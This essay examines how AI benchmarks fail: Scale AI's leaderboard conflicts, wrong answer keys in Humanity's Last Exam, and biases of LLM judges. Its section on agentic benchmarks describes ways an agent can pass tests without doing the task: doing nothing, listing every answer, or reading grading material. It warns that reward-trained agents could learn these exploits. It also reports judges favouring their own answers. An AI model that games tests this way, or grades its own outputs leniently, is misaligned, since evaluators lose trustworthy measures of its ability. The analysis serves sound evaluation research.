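Scale AI hires people to write and label the examples that developers use to train models. In May 2024 it launched the SEAL leaderboards, which ranked models on coding, mathematics, following instructions and working in several languages. In *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), the company called itself a "third-party model evaluator" and said its private questions "can't be gamed".

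Scale paid for these tests itself. By default, it ranked a developer's models only the first time it sent that developer the questions, because after that the developer could have logged them. If Scale made an exception for a major launch, it would grey out the entry and note the risk of a leak.

The rule deals with questions that leak through a developer's servers, but Scale also sold training data directly to developers whose models it ranked, including OpenAI and Cohere. It also sold a tool, Scale Evaluation, for finding a model's weaknesses. A version from April 2025 flagged where more training data would improve a model, according to *Scale AI* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of the Wikipedia article. Scale therefore had a commercial interest in showing customers which tests their models were failing.

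In June 2025 Meta bought a 49% non-voting stake in Scale for about $15 billion, as Axios reported in *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to work on its AI research but kept a seat on Scale's board. Within days OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale and said it had begun doing so before the deal, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025).

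Scale insisted that it was still independent. Lennon and Levinson (2025), in *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, promised that Meta would get no access to Scale's internal systems or to other customers' confidential information, and that directors would withdraw from matters in which they had a conflict. Scale's new chief executive, Jason Droege, said in Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025) that Meta had no "preferential access". Lennon and Levinson didn't mention Scale's leaderboards, although Meta, which builds its own models, now owned nearly half of Scale.

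In September 2025 Scale AI added SEAL Showdown to its leaderboards, ranking models by the votes of people in more than 100 countries, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). By then Scale had lost notable customers and announced job cuts, according to OODA Loop's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*. In March 2026 Scale expanded the lab behind the leaderboards into a larger research division called Scale Labs. Scale AI's *SEAL LLM Leaderboards* includes public and private versions of SWE-Bench Pro.

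Showdown's voters are unpaid "contributors" who get free use of leading models in return. Scale uses the same word for the people who produce its training data. If the two groups overlap, some voters may be judging models trained on data those voters produced.

### When the same people write and grade

Bansal and Maini (2025) examine that kind of overlap in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*. People who write thousands of example answers have their own ideas about what a good answer looks like, and a model trained on their work will pick these up. If the same people later grade the model, they may prefer it because it writes the way they do. This could happen even if nobody leaks a question or wants to help a client.

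Bansal and Maini tested the idea with two imaginary data companies, Alpha and Beta. GPT-4o played Alpha's staff and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played Beta's. The two models had nearly equal ratings on Chatbot Arena at the time.

1. Each company wrote answers to the same 10,000 instructions.
2. The researchers trained one copy of a small open model, Mistral, on Alpha's answers (Model A) and another copy on Beta's (Model B).
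3. Both copies answered 805 new questions.
4. GPT-4o and Claude each compared the two sets of answers and chose the better one for nearly every question.

GPT-4o split its votes almost evenly, with 407 for Model A and 396 for Model B. Claude chose Model B, which had been trained on Claude's answers, by 489 votes to 314. On an Arena-style scale, Model A would be rated 1003 with GPT-4o as the judge and 959 with Claude.

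Bansal and Maini calculate a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, and suggest that the two may judge in different ways. But the percentages differ only because Bansal and Maini divide the same 93-vote gap by different totals. Each judge cast 803 votes, so if GPT-4o gave Model A 93 more votes than Claude did, Claude must have given Model B 93 more than GPT-4o did.

A gap of 93 votes is too large to be chance, but the experiment can't show which judge was biased. If the two copies of Mistral were equally good, Claude was responsible for nearly all the bias. If Model B really was as much better as Claude's votes imply, GPT-4o was the biased judge. A third judge that had trained neither copy would have helped distinguish these cases.

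No human annotators took part, which makes it hard to apply the result to Scale. A single AI model wrote all of each company's answers, so their style was probably much more uniform than the work of thousands of people, which may exaggerate the effect. On the other hand, the imaginary companies kept their test questions out of the training data, and a real company might be less careful. The grader's taste also matters only when a question leaves room for judgment, unlike in the railway benchmark, where an answer such as 09:42 is correct regardless of who trained the model.

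Bansal and Maini don't accuse Scale of favouritism, and say they saw no such effect in SEAL's rankings at the time, before Meta's investment. Maini may also have an interest, as a member of DatologyAI, another training-data company. The paper recommends that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" about their clients and keep evaluation separate from sales, as banks must do with some of their departments. FrontierMath's contributors would have learned what they wanted to know from such a statement. It would not address annotators' preferences. To do that, Scale would need one group of people to write the training data and another to grade the tests.

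### Choosing topics that suit a client

An evaluator could also help a client by testing what the client's models already do well. Bansal and Maini argue that a company selling both training data and evaluations has an incentive to do this, but they don't measure it or name a case.

The effect could be large. In the railway example, Heron gained ten points when its developer replaced four questions about connections with four about direct trains.

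OpenAI probably didn't choose FrontierMath's subject, although it suited the company, which announced a model built for long reasoning a few weeks after the benchmark appeared. Epoch says it approached several potential funders before OpenAI agreed to pay, and the investor Nat Friedman had already funded a pilot. An adviser to Friedman wrote on LessWrong that the recommendation to use research-level problems came from the pilot. OpenAI's money may have had more effect on whether the benchmark was built at full size, since Epoch might have struggled to pay for it otherwise.

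## Humanity's Last Exam and wider audits

A benchmark can also be faulty without any conflict of interest. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions that CAIS and Scale AI released in January 2025, when leading models were scoring above 90% on older tests such as MMLU. To make the test hard, the developers kept only questions that a chosen group of models had failed. This put those models at a disadvantage and made it easy for questions with wrong answer keys to get into the test.

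### How CAIS and Scale AI chose the questions

Nearly 1,000 people, mostly academics and others with graduate degrees, wrote the questions. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 and $500 for each of the next 500, and offered co-authorship to everyone whose question they accepted. The preprint *Humanity’s Last Exam* (2025) describes the process:

1. A contributor submitted a question with its answer and a full explanation.
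2. The organisers' software put the question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. If it had no image, o1-mini and o1-preview tried it too.
3. A short-answer question went forward only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, because that might have been a lucky guess.
4. Between one and three reviewers with graduate degrees commented on the question, and the contributor improved it.
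5. The organisers and a group of trained reviewers made the final choice.

Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write questions that the models could not answer, and about 13,000 succeeded. Reviewers cut these to 6,000 candidates, according to the later journal version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by CAIS, Scale AI and the contributors. The organisers published 2,500 questions and kept others as a private held-out set, but they had already sent the private questions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic during filtering.

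Reviewers didn't have to check a contributor's full solution if that would take more than five minutes. According to their instructions, a whole review would take an estimated three to five minutes, which is very little time for a question that may need a specialist's knowledge.

### Selection against particular models

Wohnig and colleagues object that the filter is unfair to the models used for filtering. In their example, the builder keeps only tasks that one model solves and the other fails. HLE's filter selected only for failures, which has a milder effect. Suppose models A and B each solve 50 of 100 tasks, and whether A solves a task has no bearing on whether B does. If a benchmark builder keeps only the 50 tasks that A fails, A scores 0%, while B solves 25 of them and scores 50%.

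Real models tend to find the same questions hard, which reduces the unfairness. If B could solve only 5 of the 50 tasks that A failed, it would score 10%. HLE's first results look more like this case. xAI's Grok 2, which wasn't in the filter, scored only 3.0%, between GPT-4o (2.7%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (4.1%), which both were.

A better comparison is between o1, which was used to filter the questions, and DeepSeek-R1, which wasn't. The two scored similarly on many other tests at the time. On HLE's text-only questions, o1 scored 7.8% and R1 scored 8.5%. The filter may have lowered o1's score by a point or two, but not by anywhere near the 50 points in the example.

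The models used to filter the questions scored above zero partly because their answers vary between runs. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right every time, gets 40 wrong every time, and gets each of the other 20 right about half the time. The filter tests the model once on each question and keeps the 50 or so it gets wrong, including about 10 of the 20 it sometimes gets right. On a second attempt, the model will get about 5 of those 10 right, so it scores about 10% without having improved. The organisers left such questions in and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

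The objection mostly doesn't apply to later models. GPT-5, which scored 25.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 21.6%, were not in the filter. A new model might share its predecessor's weaknesses, which would lower OpenAI's scores the most because it made four of the six filter models. But GPT-5 had the highest score in the journal version, so any such handicap was probably small.

Comparisons between old and new models are less reliable. The rise from GPT-4o's 2.7% to GPT-5's 25.3% somewhat overstates progress, because the filter lowered GPT-4o's score. The organisers also list models released after HLE separately, since their developers could have seen the public questions.

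### How the filter collects wrong answers

A question can defeat every model because it is hard, or because its answer key is wrong. The filter can't tell the difference.

Suppose contributors submit 100 questions, and five have wrong keys. The models solve 80% of the 95 sound ones, which leaves 19. On the other five, a model that gives the right answer fails, so all five get through. The builder now has 24 questions, and 5 of them, or 21%, are wrong. If *w* is the share of submissions with wrong keys and *s* is the share of sound questions that the models solve, then

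share of kept questions with wrong keys = *w* / (*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *s*))

The problem gets worse as models improve:

| Sound questions that the models solve | Wrong keys among submissions | Wrong keys among kept questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 80% | 5% | 21% |
| 90% | 5% | 34% |
| 95% | 5% | 51% |

The formula assumes that no model gives the same wrong answer as the answer key, and that reviewers catch no errors. Both assumptions make the result too high, though a short review may not lower it much. About 19% of the attempts to submit a question to HLE produced one that the models answered incorrectly. If each attempt had been a separate question, an error rate of 3% among the submissions would have risen to about 16% after the filter.

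Faulty questions can get through without anyone cheating. If a chemist makes a mistake in a calculation, all the models fail the question, just as they would fail a brilliant one, and it moves closer to a prize.

### FutureHouse's audit and the organisers' reply

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for science, reported errors in HLE's chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse checked 321 text-only questions with its own literature-search agent and some outside experts. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on how one read the question. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology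 answers are wrong*.

FutureHouse had some interest in the result, since the audit also showed off its software. Its method also puts questions at a disadvantage if their answers come from unpublished laboratory experience. But the filter could easily have produced the 30% figure from a modest number of honest mistakes.

The organisers ran their own check by giving 200 questions to experts from American research universities and letting each question's author respond to any disagreement. They then removed or revised questions with problems like those found, and repeated the check on another 200. *Humanity's Last Exam* estimates from this that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public set. If the 200 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about five points either way.

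A separate check of biology, chemistry and health questions put the share of faulty questions at about 18%. When the organisers counted a question as faulty if even one expert objected, a rule they say is close to FutureHouse's approach, the figure rose to 25%. In several cases one reviewer knew a crucial fact, such as a result in a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. The organisers also say that some multiple-choice questions require only the most plausible option, which a reviewer looking for a perfect answer might reject.

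These are good reasons to use several reviewers, and they probably explain much of the gap between 18% and 30%. But the organisers' own rules required unambiguous answers that experts in the field would accept, and an 18% disagreement rate falls well short of that standard. An answer that rests on unpublished experience may be correct, but outsiders cannot check it.

### Alibaba's corrected version

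Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in *HLE-Verified*. They work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models compete on HLE. Outside experts examined each question, several leading models attempted it eight times, and Alibaba's own experts decided whether to accept it. Two outside teams then independently proposed repairs for the faulty questions.

The team accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and couldn't settle the remaining 689. The 27% accepted unchanged understates how much of HLE was sound, because many of the revisions changed only the written explanation, which isn't scored. The team also limited repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so it classed doubtful questions in other fields, such as history, as unsettled without trying to fix them.

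Zhai and colleagues don't give the number of revisions that could affect a score, but it can be estimated from their results on text-only questions. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the questions where the team had changed the problem or the answer, and 9.95 points on the whole set. If its other answers stayed the same, the changed questions make up 26% of the set (9.95/38.0). The same calculation for four other models gives almost exactly the same figure.

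The available estimates therefore differ mainly in what they count as a fault:

| Who checked | Questions checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | About 30% contradicted by published research |
| Organisers | Subset in biology, chemistry and health | About 18% disputed, or 25% if one objection is enough |
| Organisers | 200 from the whole public set | 15.4% disputed |
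| Alibaba | All 2,500 | Problem or answer changed in about 26% of text-only questions |

Some of Alibaba's changes were small, such as repairs to garbled notation, but others reversed the answer. One question was about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a "draft" model suggest the next words for the main model to accept or reject. The question asked how often the main model would accept the suggestions if both were the same model. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because the chip can use different computing routines for the two jobs, and these give slightly different results. Alibaba changed the answer to exactly 100%, as theory predicts. The original answer may have been right for real hardware, but the question should have specified whether it was about theory or real hardware.

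The corrections raised every model's score:

| Model | Original HLE | Corrected HLE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% |

The order of the models didn't change, except that Qwen3-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 were no longer tied. So HLE had ranked the models fairly well, even though its scores were a poor measure of how much they knew. The original tie may be an error, since the paper gives the two models identical original scores on both the full set and the changed questions.

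The results also fit the idea that some easy questions got into HLE because their answer keys were wrong. A question with a correct key had to be hard for models to get in, but one with a wrong key could be quite easy. After Alibaba's corrections, GPT-5.2 solved 52% of the changed questions, compared with about 40% of the rest. Grok 4.1 solved 43% and about 24%. The gap could have other causes. The rest of the set includes the unsettled questions, some of which probably still have wrong keys, and that would lower the scores. Alibaba also used models to look for errors and suggest repairs, which may have made the new answers closer to what models tend to say.

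Wrong answer keys affected another of HLE's main findings, that models are badly overconfident. Models state their confidence in each answer, and the benchmark measures the gap between that confidence and their accuracy. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly with 95% confidence looks overconfident. After the corrections, GPT-5.2's calibration error, a measure of this gap, fell from 63 to 28 on the changed questions but only from 45 to 36 on the full set. The model was still overconfident.

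### HLE-Diamond

The organisers also promised HLE-Rolling, a version they would update with corrections and new questions. In September 2026 they released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists it as half reasoning and half knowledge and gives it a 10% weight in the company's overall index of model ability.

Claude Fable 5.2 scores 80.2% on HLE-Diamond, and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 72.2%. Artificial Analysis lists a top score of 55.5% on the original HLE, which the earlier Claude Fable 5 achieved on 2,158 text-only questions. The newer model is probably better and the newer questions are probably cleaner, but separating the two effects would require the same model's score on both sets.

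Fable 5.2's score puts a rough upper limit on the remaining errors. At most about 20% of HLE-Diamond's answer keys can be wrong, assuming that a model can match a wrong key only by memorising it and that Fable 5.2 hasn't done so. The true share could be far lower. Errors matter more now than in 2025, because a test with 10% wrong keys can still separate models that score 3% and 8% but may not separate models that score 85% and 88%.

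### Reviews of many benchmarks

People found HLE's faults by solving its questions again. In *Measuring what Matters*, a November 2025 review of 445 benchmarks, Bean and colleagues instead had 29 experts read the papers that introduced the benchmarks. About 78% of the papers defined the ability being tested, but nearly half of those definitions were of abilities whose meaning experts dispute. At least 27% of the benchmarks relied on convenience sampling, meaning they used whatever questions were easy to get. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

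HLE does fairly well on two of these points. "Humanity's Last Exam" says that the benchmark tests models on expert-level academic questions with definite answers, and the journal version gives a margin of error for each score. HLE does worse on sampling, because it consists of whatever questions its contributors chose to submit. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions and engineering only 4%.

The mix of subjects can change the result. On the text-only questions in Humanity's Last Exam, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 13.4% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5%. But o3-mini got 18.6% in mathematics and only 5.2% in the humanities and social sciences, where R1 got 10.4%. If all eight subject groups counted equally, o3-mini would score 10.0% and R1 8.5%, cutting the gap from 4.9 points to 1.5. Some of the groups are small, so these averages are rough. Equal weights aren't obviously right either, but the overall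 score alone doesn't show how much it depends on mathematics.

The comparison with HLE also shows a limit of the review by Bean and colleagues, whose reviewers judged what each paper reported and didn't solve the questions again. A benchmark could define its target, sample carefully and publish error bars, and still have the wrong answer in its key for one question in six. Nobody knows how common such errors are across the 445 benchmarks. The review also covered only papers from leading conferences, which are probably better than average.

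Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 100 studies that criticise benchmarks. Besides bad data and weak construct validity, they describe tests that reflect a narrow range of cultures and languages, and a heavy focus on text although models also handle images and sound. Most tests examine a model once and alone, although people use models in long conversations and alongside other software. Researchers also keep using famous benchmarks out of habit, and some benchmarks may have faults that nobody has thought to look for. The review shows which problems researchers complain about, but not how many benchmarks have each one.

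### Tests that an idle agent can pass

Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied benchmarks for agents in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* and turned what they learned into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its two main requirements are that an agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the ability the task is meant to test, and that the grader should pass an agent only if it has completed the task.

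The benchmark τ-bench fails the second requirement. It simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. Some customers ask for things that company rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, so the right response leaves the booking database unchanged. The grader checks the database at the end, so an agent that does nothing would pass these tasks and score 38% on the airline part.

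Zhu and colleagues found several other faults:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | An agent can pass some tasks by listing every possible answer | Up to 40% too high |
| KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips | The tests try too few kinds of input | About 31% too high |
| SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs | Agents can get at the material used for grading | An agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs |
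| WebArena, a set of tasks on websites | Nobody had checked the accuracy of the AI grader | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, a set of tasks on a desktop computer | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | About 28% too low on tasks in the Chrome browser |

The effects on τ-bench and SWE-Lancer mostly reflect how much an agent could gain by exploiting flaws in the tests. An agent that tries to help the customer won't gain 40 points by accident. But developers often train agents by rewarding whatever passes a test, and an agent trained that way could learn to list every answer or do nothing.

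The researchers also applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a computer-security benchmark that some of them had helped build. This reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33%. The result is encouraging, but people who know a benchmark that well should find it easier to fix than outsiders would.

### What better construction would cure

A builder can fix many of these faults before release, and the fix works no matter who runs the test. Wrong answer keys are the clearest example, and the filter at least makes them easier to find because it gathers them in a small group of questions. In the example above, a builder who carefully checked the 24 surviving questions would find all five errors without looking at the other 76. HLE's organisers could have done this, but told reviewers that they could skip the slow checks.

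Proper checking would have been expensive but affordable. If two experts had each spent an hour on every one of the 2,500 public questions, the 5,000 hours of work would have cost $500,000 at $100 an hour, the same as HLE's prize fund. By halving the prizes, the organisers could have paid for one expert to spend an hour checking each question.

Other fixes take much less work. Before releasing an agent benchmark, builders can run one agent that does nothing and another that lists every answer, then repair any task that either one passes. They can avoid unfair selection by leaving the models used to filter questions off the leaderboard. Setting a quota for each subject, or publishing a separate score for each, would stop mathematics from dominating. Builders can also calculate margins of error with one line of arithmetic.

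Even a perfect set of questions wouldn't stop a developer from allowing extra attempts, choosing a favourable harness, training on public questions or publishing only its best result. But a sound answer key makes some of these practices easier to detect. If an outsider reruns the test and gets a lower score, the developer can't attribute the difference to faulty questions, and anyone looking for the cause can compare how each side ran the model.

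## AI models as graders of AI models

A sound answer key only helps when a question has one right answer. For essays, medical advice and other open-ended replies, benchmarks increasingly use an LLM as the judge.

The use of AI models to grade other AI models dates from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Older programs graded writing by counting the words it shared with a reference text, which works badly when good answers can differ completely. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), the cost and slowness of human graders matter most when a developer has to evaluate a model continuously during training. One recent medical study used 13,760 AI judgments, which would have taken a doctor more than a year of full-time work at ten minutes each.

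### Three forms of grading

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Ten models make 45 pairs and fifty make 1,225, so some benchmarks compare every model with a single baseline instead. The judge can also give each answer a numerical score. This is cheaper, but it can miss small differences, and scores may shift when a new judge replaces the old one. A third method is to give the judge a checklist, or rubric, with items such as "advises the patient to call an ambulance". A rubric makes the judge check specific points, but someone has to write it.

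MT-Bench, AlpacaEval, WildBench and Arena-Hard all use LLM judges. Cohere's researchers tested their Arena-trained models on Arena-Hard's 500 difficult questions, and the official judge for the benchmark's current version is Google's Gemini 2.5. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing models' dangerous capabilities, also uses an LLM judge. In medicine, OpenAI's models are the most popular judges, according to a review cited in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026).

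### Repeatability, order and length

An LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same answers. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare the same two sets of answers to Arena-Hard's questions three times, with identical instructions and the setting that is supposed to minimise randomness. The total score stayed within about one point, but between two runs, an average of 21.2% of the questions changed from a win to a tie or a loss, or the other way round.

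The changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, the judge's verdict shifted towards one model on 56 questions and towards the other on 49. A judge like this can compare two models over hundreds of questions, but it's poor at deciding whether a single answer is safe. Even the small change in the total affected the leaderboard, where the tested model ranked 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 in the three runs.

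The order of the answers can also affect a judge's choice. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, showing them each pair of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.4, but GPT-5.4 was off by 8.3 and the small Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Qwen was also among the most repeatable judges. Repeatability doesn't prove fairness, since a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable.

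Arena-Hard accounts for the order of answers by having the judge compare each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and averaging the verdicts. This doubles the number of judgments, and a judge that chooses by order alone will produce a tie regardless of how good the answers are.

Early AI judges had a reputation for favouring long answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no sign of this in the 21 judges they tested, where the correlation between extra length and a favourable verdict never exceeded 0.011. They used only one set of instructions, so results may differ on other benchmarks. Ansari and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which some judges gave long medical answers high scores even after the researchers had paired the answers with unrelated questions.

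A preference for length isn't always a fault, because longer answers are sometimes better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) gives the example of SummEval, a set of summaries graded by people, who tended to prefer the longer ones. Correcting the AI judge for length on this set made it worse at finding the best summaries.

### A judge's preference for its own answers

A model that ranks its own answers first may be biased, or it may have written the best answers. Ansari and colleagues separated the two by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer:

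1. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family answered 620 questions that practising doctors had asked.
2. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without being told who wrote them and with the order shuffled.
3. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank from its author with the average rank from the other seven judges.

All eight judges, including recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, favoured their own answers, ranking them an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer reduced this bias by 0.09 places. In simulated conversations with patients, the bias was about half as large.

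The outside judges included another model from the same family. If models from the same family also rank each other's answers too high, the true bias is larger than 1.22 places.

A model may approve its own answers because it repeats the same mistake when grading, rather than because the answers are its own. If it has learned the false claim that a drug is safe in pregnancy, it will include that claim in its answer and then mark the answer correct. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tested a related idea, that weak judges make mistakes about all answers, including their own. It compared each judge's preference for its own answers with the result for a model of similar ability. On a set of mathematics problems, this comparison removed nearly 99% of the apparent self-preference on average. On MMLU, however, 7 of the 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own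 answers.

The cause of a judge's bias hardly matters for a benchmark, because a model that shares the judge's mistaken beliefs gets an undeserved advantage even if the judge cannot recognise its own writing.

### Judges and their relatives

Developers often train models on text written by other models, so a judge may be grading a model trained on the judge's own output. In Bansal and Maini's experiment with two imaginary data companies, two judges disagreed about which company's model was better. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment of the same kind. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a small model, called a student, on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the students against each other.

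The researchers measured how far each judge's rating of its own student exceeded the average of two judges' ratings. If GPT-4o said its student won 60% of the time and Gemini put the figure at 40%, GPT-4o would be 20% above their average of 50%. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the preference fell as the link between the judge and the writer of the training data became weaker:

| Link between the judge and the writer of the training data | Average preference |
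|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, similar generation | 8.9% |
| Same family, older generation | 2.8% |

GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no preference for their own student models over each other's. They may have graded fairly, or they may have favored similar kinds of answers, a similarity this measure can't detect.

The judges did little better than guessing when asked to identify their students' answers, so they probably reacted to style rather than authorship. Having another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style cut the preference between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Mathematical questions produced the least bias. These judges date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently, but *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work from the same year in which judges still favoured models from their own family,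 even when they graded with a rubric.

### An audit of Arena-Hard Auto

A rubric helps only if the judge follows it. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested whether four judges did so on Arena-Hard Auto, an earlier version of Arena-Hard. The judges compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. If a judge bases its verdict on those criteria, its five scores should largely predict the verdict.

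The judges' scores on individual criteria often didn't account for their verdicts. The scores left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 52% to 61% for QwQ-32B and 71% to 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The judges also struggled to distinguish between the criteria. For most pairs of criteria, the rankings had a correlation above 0.93. Agreement that close is suspicious even though good models may be better at nearly everything, because the most complete answer is rarely the most concise.

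The audit probably overstates how often judges ignored their instructions. Judges were prompted to consider how much each criterion mattered in the subject at hand, but the statistical model used the same weights for every question. A judge that followed this instruction by putting accuracy first in mathematics and style first in poetry would therefore have looked inconsistent. The audit also used its own five criteria rather than those of the standard benchmark, and all four judges are now old models.

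Feuer and colleagues also warn about converting verdicts into chess-style ratings. After that step, the five criteria explained almost all the remaining variation. Averaging hundreds of verdicts helps cancel random errors, as Yorke's reruns show. But it doesn't cancel a consistent preference for one model's style, and the leaderboard looks equally tidy whether or not that preference is present.

### How to correct a judge's score

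Suppose the railway enthusiasts add open questions to Timetable-40, such as what to tell a traveller whose last train is cancelled. An LLM judge marks each reply right or wrong. It accepts 90% of right replies and 20% of wrong ones. If a rival's model is right 60% of the time, its apparent score is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, or 62%.

The two kinds of error nearly cancel. Now suppose the judge is an older version of Heron and accepts 30% of wrong replies from its own family. Heron is also right 60% of the time, but its apparent score is

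0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66, or 66%.

Heron leads by four points without being any better.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If *p* is the apparent score, *q*₁ the share of right replies that the judge accepts and *q*₀ the share of wrong replies that it rejects, then

true score = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

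For the rival, this gives (0.62 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.9 − 1), or 60%. For Heron, *q*₀ is 0.7, and the formula again gives 60%.

To find *q*₀ and *q*₁, people and the judge must first grade the same sample, which must contain both right and wrong replies. Labels for the rival's replies can't be used to correct Heron's score. If the enthusiasts used the rival's *q*₀ of 0.8, Heron's corrected score would be 65.7%, and its false lead would grow from four points to nearly six. Self-preference makes the judge's error rates differ between models, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that one labelled sample can serve several models only if those rates are the same for all of them.

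The formula also works badly with a weak judge. If a judge accepts 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, the formula divides by the difference, 0.1, so an error of one point in the apparent score becomes an error of ten points in the corrected score.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether pairs of comments from reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 recognised 87% of the similar pairs and 97% of the dissimilar ones. The researchers used these rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs, assuming that it was equally accurate on all of them.

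More AI verdicts can't make up for a shortage of human labels. If people had labelled only 100 right and 100 wrong replies, the rival's corrected score would have a margin of error of about seven points either way, even if the AI judge graded a million more replies. People could get the same precision by grading 200 of the rival's replies themselves, without the judge.

### Why a judge saves at most half the labels

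One of the more efficient formulas, prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's average grade over a large set of replies and adjusts it by the average difference between human and AI grades on a small set. By choosing how much weight to give the judge, an evaluator could make 200 human labels for the rival's replies about as informative as 400.

An AI judge can replace only a limited share of human labels when an evaluator tests the best models. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that a judge no better than the model it grades can replace at most half of them. An evaluator who needs 1,000 human labels without a judge will still need at least 500 with one, no matter how many replies the judge grades.

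The proof makes several assumptions:

- Each reply is either right or wrong, and the human labels are correct.
- People label a random sample of the replies.
- The method must give the right score on average, without relying on a theory of which questions the judge gets wrong.
- The judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model is right.

The last condition makes sense only if grading a reply is about as hard as writing one.

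Dorner and colleagues first show that the possible saving depends on the correlation *ρ* between the judge's grades and the human labels. They use the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result about the precision of estimates, to show that no method can make the human labels worth more than 1/(1 − *ρ*²) times their number. Then they show that *ρ*² can't exceed one half if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model it grades.

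Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge grades 90 of those 100 answers correctly. At best, the judge rejects all ten wrong answers but also ten right ones. Half of its 20 rejections are false alarms, and *ρ*² is 0.44. If the model and judge remain equally accurate, this best-case value approaches 0.5 as errors become rarer, but never exceeds it. If the judge in the example instead accepts all 100 answers, its grades are useless, although it still agrees with people 90% of the time.

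The railway judge would become less useful as the models improved. It saves about half the human labels when the rival is right 60% of the time. If the rival improved to 90% and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the judge would agree with people on 89% of replies but save less than a third of the labels.

In experiments with 2024 models, the possible saving was often well below half. On MMLU, it exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2-7B or, slightly, when the judge could express its uncertainty as a probability.

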